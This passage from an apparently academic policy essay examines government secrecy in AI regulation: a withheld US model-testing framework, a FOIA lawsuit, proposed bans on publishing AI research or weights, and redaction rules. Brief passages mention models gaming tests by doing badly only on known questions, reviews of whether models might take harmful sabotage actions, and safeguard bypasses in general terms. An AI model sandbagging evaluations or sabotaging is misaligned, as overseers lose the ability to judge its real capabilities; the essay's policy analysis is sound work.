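Critics think companies can't realistically refuse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as a "de facto involuntary" preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Their best evidence is what happened in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the administration had first "tried to get Anthropic to pause" the release but failed. The directive followed, and on 26 June OpenAI confirmed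 that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted entities. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration.

Coercion in Nozick's sense requires a credible threat, and no public document contains a threat against developers who stay out of the framework. But a company that had seen Anthropic refuse a request and then lose its models worldwide could reasonably interpret the next request as a threat. De Mooy (2026) suggests in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the laboratories probably calculated that resisting would harm them more than complying.

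The sequence is suggestive but isn't proof, because the Amazon report gave officials a separate reason to act and the directive rested on export law, not on the executive order. Some companies may also want the testing, so the framework may coerce only some developers. In its June post, Anthropic offered designated government partners early access to its most capable models and said the rules should become strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

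Even a freely made agreement between the government and a developer affects people who had no part in it. A hospital or a small security firm may have to wait for a model that its competitor on the trusted-partner list already has. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations have access. An excluded organisation faces no threat of a fine, so its complaint is less serious than the complaint against the training ban, but it is still disadvantaged by a public decision that nobody has explained to it.

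### The decision not to publish

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. It would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to The Next Web. The next day Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three sources, that the administration did not plan to release the framework and that only companies in the process would get the details. An unnamed official said that the reason wasn't classification, and that things being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

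A few companies have seen at least some of the rules. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, and on 4 August the White House went over the completed version with invited firms at staff level. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), those firms agreed to the arrangement. Protect Democracy says neither the public nor Congress has seen the rules.

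Outsiders learned what they know of the contents from people at or near those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, which anyone can download. Protect Democracy's court brief, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), adds other reported terms. During the thirty days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log access to it and restrict even its own employees' use of it. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review, with no single office in charge.

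If these reports are accurate, publishing the rules wouldn't be obviously dangerous. Knowing that the government has thirty days wouldn't help an attacker, but a developer who has nearly finished a model badly needs to know whether it counts as state of the art.

### The fight over the records

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. It also asked who was taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. It made the same requests about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse set up under the same executive order to coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), part of the White House, replied that it would need more than the usual twenty days. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

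The group asked only for what it called the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It argued that the request was urgent because the government applies the rules afresh to each new model, so records released after an ordinary lawsuit would describe decisions nobody could still influence. Congress was also deciding whether to renew the liability protections that GOLD EAGLE depends on, without having seen the terms on which companies take part.

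The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a post on a small blog, gives the most detailed description of the refusal. By its account, ONCD wrote on 30 October that it was withholding 30 records, 60 pages in all, and that it could not release any part of them. The accompanying index divides them as follows:

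| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 cybersecurity law; privileged advice and deliberation |
| Draft executive order of 24 May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority | 7 | Privileged advice and deliberation only |
| 28 messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners may have early access to a model | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

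The government now says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because FOIA's national security exemption protects classified records. Officials may have classified the framework after that remark, the seven pages may quote the secret threshold, or the official may have been wrong. But if only the threshold were sensitive, the government would probably black it out and release the rest. It says that it can't separate anything.

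Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by early November. Sean Cairncross, the ONCD head who implemented the executive order, has since lost his job. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* also reports that Democrats will take control of Congress in January. Their committees could demand to see the framework behind closed doors even if the court lets the administration keep it from the public. People with a motive to find fault with the framework would then see it, but excluded companies would learn nothing more.

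### Which secrets could a hazard justify?

The two cases look different once evidence, criteria, procedure and legal basis are separated.

| | June directive | Testing framework | Could a hazard argument cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The letter gave no specific rationale, according to Anthropic, which later described the Amazon report in outline | The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers, not the public | Yes, for working techniques and detailed test results |
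| Criteria | Commerce is not known to have published any | The benchmark is classified, reportedly along with the threshold; the criteria for choosing partners are unpublished | For test questions, yes; for general categories of danger, mostly no |
| Procedure | Commerce is not known to have published a route to reinstatement | The government withholds the text, and the press has reported parts of it | Hardly |
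| Legal basis | The letter invoked export rules, and the press published it | The order names no specific statute, and the government withholds the record it cites | No |

The argument that disclosure is hazardous is strongest for evidence. A method of getting past a model's safeguards is dangerous to publish while it still works. Unlike the finding behind the training ban, it usually becomes safer to publish with time, because the developer can block it. If Anthropic's new classifier works as well as the company says, the case for secrecy was considerably weaker on 30 June than on 12 June.

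The argument also depends on how serious the evidence was. If Anthropic is right that much weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, publishing the report would have given attackers very little. The government can fairly say the details were too dangerous to release only if it rejects Anthropic's account. It could have explained its disagreement without describing the technique, for instance by saying whether it thought the bypass would work on more dangerous tasks.

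Testing results raise the same problem more often, because the government may produce them for every covered model. A list of the systems that a new model can break into would be much more useful to a criminal than the fact that the model failed. De Mooy cites reports that, soon after the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, which would hide both the details and the failure.

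### Publishing the threshold without the test

There is a good argument for keeping the benchmark classified. Secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect, as Hickok (2026) concedes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, which criticises the order. The White House has also argued that its national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Secret tests are also harder to cheat, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on only those and get it past the review with its other abilities intact.

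De Mooy replies that the government has already solved a similar problem. For decades, officials have published export-control thresholds for sensitive technology, such as encryption key length or hardware performance, while keeping their assessment methods classified. A company could tell whether a rule covered its product without knowing how the government would assess it. She proposes that officials likewise keep their AI tests secret but publish a limit on computing power or the kinds of ability that trigger a review.

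This mostly answers the argument about adversaries, but the division is harder to make for AI than it was for encryption. Anyone can measure the length of an encryption key, which roughly indicates how hard the encryption is to break. The order concerns what a model can do in cyber operations, and a precise threshold for that would have to refer to a test. A threshold such as "finds a certain share of the vulnerabilities in this set of programs" is of little use to a developer that doesn't have the set.

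Computing power is easier to publish. Earlier federal policy set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in training, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. But De Mooy admits that this is only a screen. Developers can stay just below the threshold, more efficient algorithms make it less meaningful every year, and a little further training can change what a model does without adding much computation. So computing power is safer to publish than the criterion the government wants to hide, but it is a worse measure of danger.

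Using both a public limit and a secret test would avoid much of this difficulty. A developer would know from the limit to expect a review, and the result of the secret test would then determine what happens to the model. The developer could plan for the thirty days and argue in public that the limit was too low. It still might not learn why its model failed, which would leave it in roughly the same position as the company under the training ban. But the restriction would apply to one model and follow an examination, which seems a smaller wrong than a prohibition on everybody.

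The June directive concerned a model already on the market, so it needed a different criterion, one for how serious a bypass must be before the government may withdraw the model. Commerce may not have had such a criterion to hide. Anthropic says that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass. If that is right, the complaint should be that officials acted without a criterion, not that they kept one secret.

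Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of a bypass, with four factors: how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic may have framed these factors in its own favor, since it defends Fable on the first one. Still, the scale shows that a severity standard can be public while the bypasses it measures stay secret.

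### Secret procedures and missing laws

The argument that disclosure would be dangerous is weakest for procedure. De Mooy observes that nobody outside the process knows when the thirty days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out. An attacker couldn't use that information, but Protect Democracy argues that without it Congress can't oversee the programme, courts can't review decisions they can't identify, and excluded companies can't find out why they are excluded.

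The list of trusted partners is a partial exception. Organisations with early access to a model like Mythos are tempting targets for thieves, which is a security reason not to name them. The index gives a more commercial reason, which is that the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. Neither reason applies to the rules for choosing partners. Someone would need to see those rules to judge whether the administration was rewarding its friends, which is one of Protect Democracy's stated worries.

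According to Bot Mutiny's description of the index, the government withholds the one record about legal authority solely to protect privileged communications and deliberation. It hasn't claimed that revealing its legal basis would be dangerous. Officials need candid legal advice, and a draft with lawyers' comments may deserve protection, but the government could name the statute it relies on without releasing the draft.

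The administration may have no statute to cite. Just Security notes that the order invokes no existing statutory authority, and argues that the administration could not lawfully have made the scheme mandatory without invoking such authority or getting a new law from Congress. A truly voluntary scheme might not need a statute, since officials may generally ask companies for help. The administration can therefore defend not citing one only as long as developers are free to refuse, and developers can't be sure they are without seeing the terms.

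The executive order's secrecy is easier to defend for its benchmark than for its voluntary framework. The order disclosed in advance that the benchmark would be classified, which at least allows the open debate about secrecy that defenders of second-order publicity ask for. It contained no notice that the framework's rules would be secret too.

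## Are bans on publishing AI research harder to justify?

The US government kept its own testing rules from the public, but a state can also forbid other people to publish what they know. Suppose the legislature adds a clause to the two-year training ban that makes it a crime to publish research on the danger that prompted the ban. The clause is a secrecy mandate, a rule that forbids publishing or sharing specified AI research, model weights or findings.

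The clause is less demanding than the ban in one respect, because a company can obey it by keeping quiet. But with the ban alone, outsiders could still argue about it using any evidence they can find. An independent laboratory might publish a similar result, which would let the public assess the case for the ban, or a result that undermines the finding. The clause forbids publishing the first result and probably the second, since it is hard to refute an experiment convincingly without describing it.

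Suppose the finding contains an error, and five laboratories doing similar work each have an independent 40% chance of finding it. Without the clause, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of them finds the error and can publish it. Under the clause, a laboratory that finds the error could tell only the authorities, who may have made it themselves.

Mokrosinska describes a similar problem with secret programmes. People most need debate when they disagree about whether there is an emergency and how much secrecy it calls for, but secrecy cuts that debate short. Her example is the US National Security Agency's surveillance programme. Until Edward Snowden exposed it, the public couldn't discuss how much privacy it would give up for security. Chinen (2009), in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, adds that governments can subtly coerce people by using secrecy to distort the picture of the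 world on which public decisions depend.

Both write mainly about governments that conceal their own information. A secrecy mandate also covers what citizens discover for themselves, so it seems to need a stronger justification.

### Precise, vague or secret

Suppose researchers found that two well-known training methods could be used together to train a dangerous model on a few ordinary computers. Anyone who read a law against publishing research on that combination would learn which two methods to combine.

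The legislature could instead forbid "research that dangerously increases AI capabilities". This wording reveals almost nothing, but a researcher with a faster way to train models couldn't tell whether the ban applied to her. If the penalty were prison, careful people would keep quiet about a lot of harmless work. Officials could also use the law against researchers they disliked.

The remaining option is to write a precise rule and keep it secret, but such a rule can't guide anyone. A researcher would learn that she had broken it only when the authorities acted against her, after her paper was already online.

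The philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses rules like this in *Secret Law and the Value of Publicity* (2009), which was prompted by secret US Justice Department opinions that reinterpreted the laws on interrogation and surveillance. He accepts that a secret law can be valid by a legal system's own criteria, although a whole legal system couldn't be secret. But he thinks secret law makes officials unaccountable and rules ineffective. He also thinks law shapes how people understand themselves as citizens, which it can't do if they don't know what it says.

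Mokrosinska holds that an authority has to be open only with the people it directs, which might let the state keep its reasons from everyone else. This is hard to apply to a secrecy mandate, because the mandate has to guide anyone who might make the discovery, and the state doesn't know who they are.

A government can find some of the people it wants to restrict if they come forward first. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can order a patent applicant not to publish, disclose or even use an invention. The order can be precise because only the inventor and a few officials need to see it. This avoids most of the dilemma between precision and secrecy, but it works only because inventors submit their work to get patents. The public also can't judge whether officials are using the power well, because it can't see the inventions they have suppressed.

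### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's own secrecy policy of 2018 restricted nobody else, but some of its researchers have since drafted rules that would. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Alongside limits on training runs and computer chips, Article VIII would restrict:

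- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase what models can do or dramatically reduce the computing power needed;
- ways to spread training over many sites, or otherwise evade the treaty's limits;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for more powerful or efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities. A new technical body would divide the restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" work, which they must prevent. The treaty would also bar its members from sharing prohibited research in any way, including by teaching or publishing it.

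The technical body would therefore decide what people may publish. Its Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would interpret the categories, propose changes and answer researchers' questions. If waiting posed a security risk, the body's head could move the boundary at once. The change would lapse after thirty days unless it was approved by an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. Even if researchers in other countries knew exactly where the boundary was, they could reasonably complain that two foreign governments controlled what they could publish.

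The reasons for restricting research are public. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. The treaty would let people keep unmonitored AI chips with a combined capacity of up to 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If that trend continued, the limit would have to fall by two-thirds each year to give the same protection, reaching a single H100 in about two and a half years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which the drafters consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

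They also worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the required computing power by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips.

They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Critics can dispute their figures, or their belief that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, a belief they say they won't fully defend in the paper. But people can assess the proposal without having to trust reasons that are kept secret.

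That could change once the treaty was in force. Suppose the division rules that a researcher's method is prohibited because it works unusually well with something in another group's unpublished paper. It can't explain the decision to her without revealing what that something is. Article VIII requires the division to answer questions about the boundary, but not to publish its rulings or its reasons.

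The draft comes closest to solving the dilemma in a different article, which would limit medium-sized training runs to a list of *permitted* techniques. Developers could see what they may do without learning which methods are dangerous, although a refusal to add a method to the list would be a hint. Restricting publications this way would be much harsher, because a new idea can't already be on a list of known ones.

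A follow-up paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), leaves open which research a treaty should ban and catalogues 28 ways to check compliance. These include requiring researchers in sensitive areas to register their plans and reviewing their results before publication, perhaps automatically. Like a patent secrecy order, a review gives each author a definite answer without publicly announcing what is dangerous.

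Scher thinks the penalties for illegal research could plausibly include prison. He guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. He also warns that governments could misuse some of these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. That risk is greater if the definition of illegal research is vague, because an official who blocks an embarrassing paper can more easily claim that the definition covers it.

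### The Gladstone report

The best-known American proposal concerns publishing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's permission. TIME reported that *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), an action plan written for the US State Department, advised authorities to "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail time for violations. The department published no endorsement of the plan.

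Harris and colleagues wanted Congress to create a regulator that could make rules and license AI development. They suggested basing its limits on how long a newcomer would need to train a model as good as the best existing ones. In their example, the limits would give the government at least 18 months before anyone could match GPT-4. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post *On the Gladstone Report*, someone writing as one of the authors stressed that all the numerical limits were only illustrations. The commenter explained that any fixed number would soon be out of date, so the regulator would need broad freedom to set its own.

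Much of the plan's reasoning is public. It argues that criminals or hostile states could turn advanced AI into a weapon, that developers might lose control of it, and that openly released models spread especially easily. But the plan also draws on conversations with more than two hundred people, including informal contacts at leading laboratories, and cites its authors' own earlier survey for some claims about risk. Mowshowitz mostly agrees with the plan's account but thinks it wouldn't convince an informed sceptic.

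A reader could think the public arguments justify a licensing system but not jailing people for publishing model weights. In July 2024, NTIA, a US agency for telecommunications and information policy, found too little evidence to conclude that restrictions on weights were warranted, and recommended keeping the option open. If NTIA was right, justifying a criminal ban in 2024 would have required either unpublished evidence or a lower standard of proof. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the public evidence might now support a stricter rule.

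According to The Decoder's *Ban on open source AI models*, the report also warned regulators against relying on safety tests, because developers who know the questions can adapt their models to pass. A regulator that used tests to decide which weights were too dangerous to release would therefore have the same reason as the US government to keep the test questions secret.

### Nuclear secrets that are "born secret"

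The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 handled the dilemma by publicly defining a very broad category of restricted information. The category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, except what officials decided was safe to publish. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

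In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had put it together from interviews and unclassified sources, but the government argued that the result was still restricted data, and a federal judge temporarily blocked publication. The government submitted part of its evidence in secret, so the magazine's lawyers saw material they couldn't discuss with their clients.

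By suing, the government also revealed that Morland had got something important right. Even if a vague law doesn't name a secret, officials can reveal it by enforcing the law. That September, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine published the article soon afterwards, and the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the born-secret rule violates freedom of speech.

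People could understand why the category existed because everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb does. But the question in the case was whether this article helped anyone build one, which was much harder for outsiders to judge.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu in much the way people do. The groups submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them.

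In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let others repeat the work. The advice came from a government body and the journals took it seriously, but it wasn't binding, so it was not a secrecy mandate. The public learned what kind of result was considered too dangerous to print in full, and roughly why. Defenders of secrecy mandates usually say that they, too, want to withhold only the details.

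The board reversed itself at the end of March 2012. It voted unanimously to support publication of Kawaoka's revised paper, and by twelve to six to support Fouchier's. The researchers had clarified their results, including that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. The board also accepted that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains. Both papers appeared within three months, after the Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence for his.

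At the closed March meeting, members heard the researchers' new data and a classified briefing from intelligence officials. Once the papers were published, any virologist could check the scientific reasons for the reversal, but nobody outside the meeting could tell how much the briefing had influenced the vote. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter leaked to the press that the organisers had designed the agenda to produce the result they got.

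The dispute supports both sides. A small group with access to the full evidence changed its mind, but partly because the authors knew the board's objections and could answer them. A researcher who breaks a secret rule, or whose reviewers can't explain their decision, can't do that. The first recommendation also shows that experts can misjudge a danger when they work from incomplete papers.

### Justifying a category without listing its members

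Defenders of secrecy mandates can point out that ordinary laws also forbid publishing information that can't be listed publicly. A law against publishing stolen passwords isn't illegitimate just because it doesn't list them. Everyone understands what a thief can do with a password, and anyone who has one knows what it is. The defence works when people can judge why a kind of information is dangerous without seeing specific examples, and when anyone who has such information can tell that the law covers it.

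Details of software vulnerabilities meet both conditions fairly well. The public can study thousands of flaws that are safe to discuss because they have been repaired, and a researcher who has written a working attack knows that the flaw can be exploited. Security researchers often give a software maker a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish it. A mandate requiring a similar delay would postpone criticism rather than suppress it.

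An indefinite mandate would be much worse, because a company could use it to hide its negligence. Ways around an AI model's safeguards are a difficult case because, if Anthropic is right that developers probably can't make any model fully resistant to them, a rule that lasts until the flaw is fixed might last forever.

Model weights are also easy to recognise. A developer knows when it is about to release them, and a regulator can name a model in public without revealing any of its weights. Citizens can debate how openly weights should be released. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) encourages open weights, while *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several levels of release, with more openness for models that their developers have shown to be safe.

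A ban on publishing weights removes some of the evidence critics would use. The Action Plan says academic researchers often rely on access to weights for rigorous experiments, and NTIA's *Policy Approaches* lists lost transparency as a drawback of restricting that access. But researchers could still publish what they learned from older open models or from supervised access to new ones. This makes a ban on weights easier to justify than a ban on papers, provided the state publishes its criteria. If officials used a secret test to decide which models the ban covered, as the US testing framework apparently allows, a developer might not know whether a release was legal until the government told it.

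Training methods are the hardest case, because the person who invents one often can't tell whether it belongs to the forbidden category. MIRI had the same problem with its results in 2018. Scher notes that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and that some of the most important advances show their full benefit only at large scale. A student with a modest improvement on a small model may not know whether it "significantly" increases capabilities. Reviewers would also be guessing, and the experiment needed to find out might itself be illegal.

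MIRI's researchers can answer that extinction would be so bad that avoiding it is worth losing a lot of harmless research. That argument is public, and someone who shares their estimate of the risk could reasonably accept a broad rule because of it. But people outside MIRI can check the estimate of threefold yearly progress because researchers have published their models and methods. If the treaty stopped them from publishing, citizens would find it much harder to tell whether the trend had continued, and so whether the ban was still necessary.

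## What would have to be disclosed?

A state that can't safely publish a finding can still publish a great deal about it. Suppose the sponsors of the two-year training ban ask what they owe the public if they keep only the finding itself secret. Nobody seems to have answered this for AI restrictions in general, though De Mooy proposes standards for the US testing framework. Most of an answer follows from the complaints that citizens could fairly make about a secret finding. The sponsors should publish:

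1. the fact that they are withholding something, and why;
2. the conclusion it supports, and whether the restriction depends on it;
3. the value judgement that connects the risk to the restriction;
4. who reviewed the material, who chose them, what interests they have and whether anyone dissented;
5. the rule's criteria and legal basis;
6. a way to appeal;
7. a date for reviewing the restriction or releasing the material.

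### Why citizens need each item

Citizens can't ask for the release of a secret they have never heard of, so the sponsors have to admit that they have one. They also have to give a reason for keeping it that somebody can check. Stirnimann argues in *The Publicity Principle and State Secrecy* that decisions to conceal information should be accountable to at least one other "pair of eyes", unaffiliated with the concealing authority. An inspector can check whether a finding is too dangerous to publish or whether a contract forbids its release, but "security reasons" is too vague to check.

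If the holders of a secret finding state what it concludes, they can't use it to justify everything they want. The ban has a size limit and a two-year term, and the finding might justify only the limit. An experiment could show that runs above a certain size are dangerous without showing how long researchers will need to make them safe. The two-year term would then depend on an ordinary estimate, which anyone could dispute. The sponsors should also say which weaker rule they would support without the finding. Legislators could vote for that rule instead, and if the finding turned out to be wrong, everyone would know which part of the law to repeal.

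The value judgement is usually safe to publish because it concerns how much risk people should accept, which doesn't help an attacker. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a transparency law for AI developers, makes part of such a judgement by defining how severe a catastrophic risk must be. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage to property. The law sets no specific probability and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The sponsors of a ban should say how likely the harm has to be to justify the ban, and why a milder rule wouldn't be enough.

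Citizens can hardly estimate how often a panel confirms false alarms if they don't know who sat on it or who chose the members. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets a useful minimum by defining an independent outsider as someone who doesn't depend on a company financially, operationally or managerially, and whose conclusions the company doesn't control. Reviewers of the ban should also be independent of the government and of any company that gains when its rivals stop. The sponsors should report every panel they consulted, including any that disagreed with them, and give dissenters' reasons where that is safe. Without those reasons, citizens can't tell whether a dissenter thought the experiment was worthless or wanted a three-year ban.

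A company needs the criteria in order to obey the rule, and a judge needs the legal basis to tell whether the government has exceeded its powers.

De Mooy points out that a developer can't meaningfully challenge a decision it doesn't understand. She wants the government to explain its evidence, reasoning and standard of review in writing, with only narrow national-security redactions, and to allow an appeal to a different authority. An appeal is difficult if the company's lawyers aren't allowed to read the decisive evidence. A court could let a security-cleared lawyer read it and argue the company's side, as British courts do in some national-security cases. But that lawyer couldn't ask the company's engineers whether the experiment looked wrong. Letting an engineer read the finding would help, but it would also reveal the finding to someone whose employer wants to start a large run.

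A date matters mostly because of what happens when it arrives. If the ban continues until someone proves it unnecessary, the burden of proof falls on people who can't see the finding. De Mooy proposes the opposite default for the US government's reviews of new models. When the time ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a defined legal power and stated their grounds. The training ban could similarly lapse unless the legislature renewed it. It may never be safe to publish the finding, but the sponsors can always promise that new reviewers will examine it. De Mooy adds that if officials repeatedly fail to report, their authority should expire or return to the legislature.

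### Heavier restrictions need more disclosure

A state shouldn't have to disclose all seven items to make companies report large training runs. Reporting costs companies little, and officials can easily withdraw the requirement, so they could reasonably impose it by publishing the criteria and legal basis and acknowledging any secret evidence. A mistaken two-year ban would do much more damage, and the people harmed would have a stronger claim to contest it, so its sponsors should publish everything on the list. For an indefinite ban on research, with prison for offenders, sponsors should also have to get independent scientists to repeat the decisive experiment, if anyone can do that safely.

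Duration matters partly because urgency excuses a missing disclosure only for as long as it takes to prepare one. Officials who discover an urgent danger on a Friday can't convene an independent panel by Monday. But if convening one takes thirty days, that excuse covers only about 4% of a two-year ban. So officials should begin with a short emergency order and publish the remaining items before they extend it. A government could abuse this by issuing one thirty-day order after another, so the time under successive orders should be added together. The June directive against Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks, which could excuse the lack of an outside panel but probably not the lack of any stated conclusion.

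The harder a restriction is to undo, the earlier officials have to explain it. If they delay a researcher's paper for a month, the researcher can still publish it afterwards, so a late explanation may be tolerable. If a law required a company to delete a model, the deletion could not be reversed, so officials would have to explain it beforehand. The training ban is somewhere in between. The company could start its run in the third year, but by then its engineers might have left and its foreign rivals might be ahead.

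A claim of great danger can justify acting quickly for a short time. But the claim depends on the secret finding, while everyone can see the burdens of a long restriction, so the claim shouldn't reduce what the sponsors must disclose to justify one.

### Redaction rules in California, New York and the European Union

Legislators have already written rules for publishing documents with parts withheld. These rules cover what AI developers disclose about their own models, not what a government owes the people it restricts, but they show which items on the list lawmakers have considered practical. The New York column describes the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as revised by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

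| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for removing material | The developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The same | Keeping safety and security measures effective; sensitive commercial information |
| What readers learn about a removal | Its "character and justification", as far as the grounds for secrecy allow | The same | The measure on publication requires no explanation |
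| What happens to the full version | The developer keeps the removed information for five years | The same | The EU's AI Office gets a fuller report |
| Whether a conclusion depends on the removed material | The redaction clause doesn't require developers to say | The same | The measure on publication doesn't require companies to say |

The two American laws come close to the first item on the list. A reader should learn roughly what kind of material is missing and why. But suppose a developer reports that its model poses little risk and blacks out the only experiment that supports this. It could apparently comply by labelling the gap "evaluation details, removed for public safety", and readers wouldn't know that the conclusion depended on the missing experiment. Hiding an experiment that *contradicted* the conclusion would be riskier for the developer, because both laws forbid materially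 misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The developer also decides, at least initially, which redactions are "necessary". Martinez (2025) finds it unclear which justifications suffice under the California law and how much a developer may remove. The law names only the developer's own trade secrets, for example, but a developer might also remove a business partner's secrets and say that another statute requires it. Large developers must summarise how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but readers can't tell from that who chose the evaluators or whether the evaluators disagreed.

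New York's original RAISE Act would have let the state's attorney general and homeland security division obtain a developer's unredacted safety protocol on request, according to *Guide to the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed that version in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026. The amended redaction clause does not include this right of access. A new state office may consider requiring developers to submit their safety frameworks, and a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

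The European code, which companies choose to sign, requires less disclosure to the public and more to officials. Signatories promise to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. But they also promise to send the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, according to the text reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025). The office can also ask for detailed evaluation results, so someone outside the company can compare the public summary with this material.

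That provides the second reviewer Stirnimann calls for when a company keeps the secret. When a regulator imposes a restriction and conceals its own reasons, another body, such as a court or a legislative committee, has to check them.

### What METR says about missing passages

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models pose little risk of causing a catastrophe, and removes some passages from the public versions. METR has read several of these reports with the passages included. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which considered whether models might take harmful actions of their own. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a commentary on LessWrong, praises Anthropic for making clear which of its beliefs depended on redacted evidence. According to the commentary,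 METR checked that the redactions were justified and that the hidden evidence supported those beliefs. This arrangement is better than California's rule because readers know which conclusions they are taking on trust and whom they are trusting.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research. It read five passages missing from the public version, saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* (2026), METR tries to indicate every place where nonpublic evidence informed its conclusions.

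In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, METR states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A government that could honestly say the same about a ban, without exceptions, could make its case without the secret evidence.

However, a reviewer can vouch only for what it has seen. Anthropic could satisfy METR about the five missing passages but still have left something out of the version it shared with METR. A company can also change its report after the review. METR (2026) dealt with this by publishing both its original review of the section on automated research and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences.

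Some risk reports get no outside review. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, could request one for the August 2026 report but had not. When a state relies on secret evidence, outside review should be mandatory.

### Proving later what somebody knew

Citizens might worry that the sponsors will improve the finding before they publish it. A cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file, can rule this out. Changing one comma in the file produces a different string, and with a good method nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string. The sponsors could publish the finding's hash on the day the ban passed. When they released the finding, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hadn't changed since that day.

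Anthropic has reportedly published hashes for unpatched software vulnerabilities. Once it is safe to release the details, the company can prove that it had written them down by the time it published the hashes, without having told attackers where to look.

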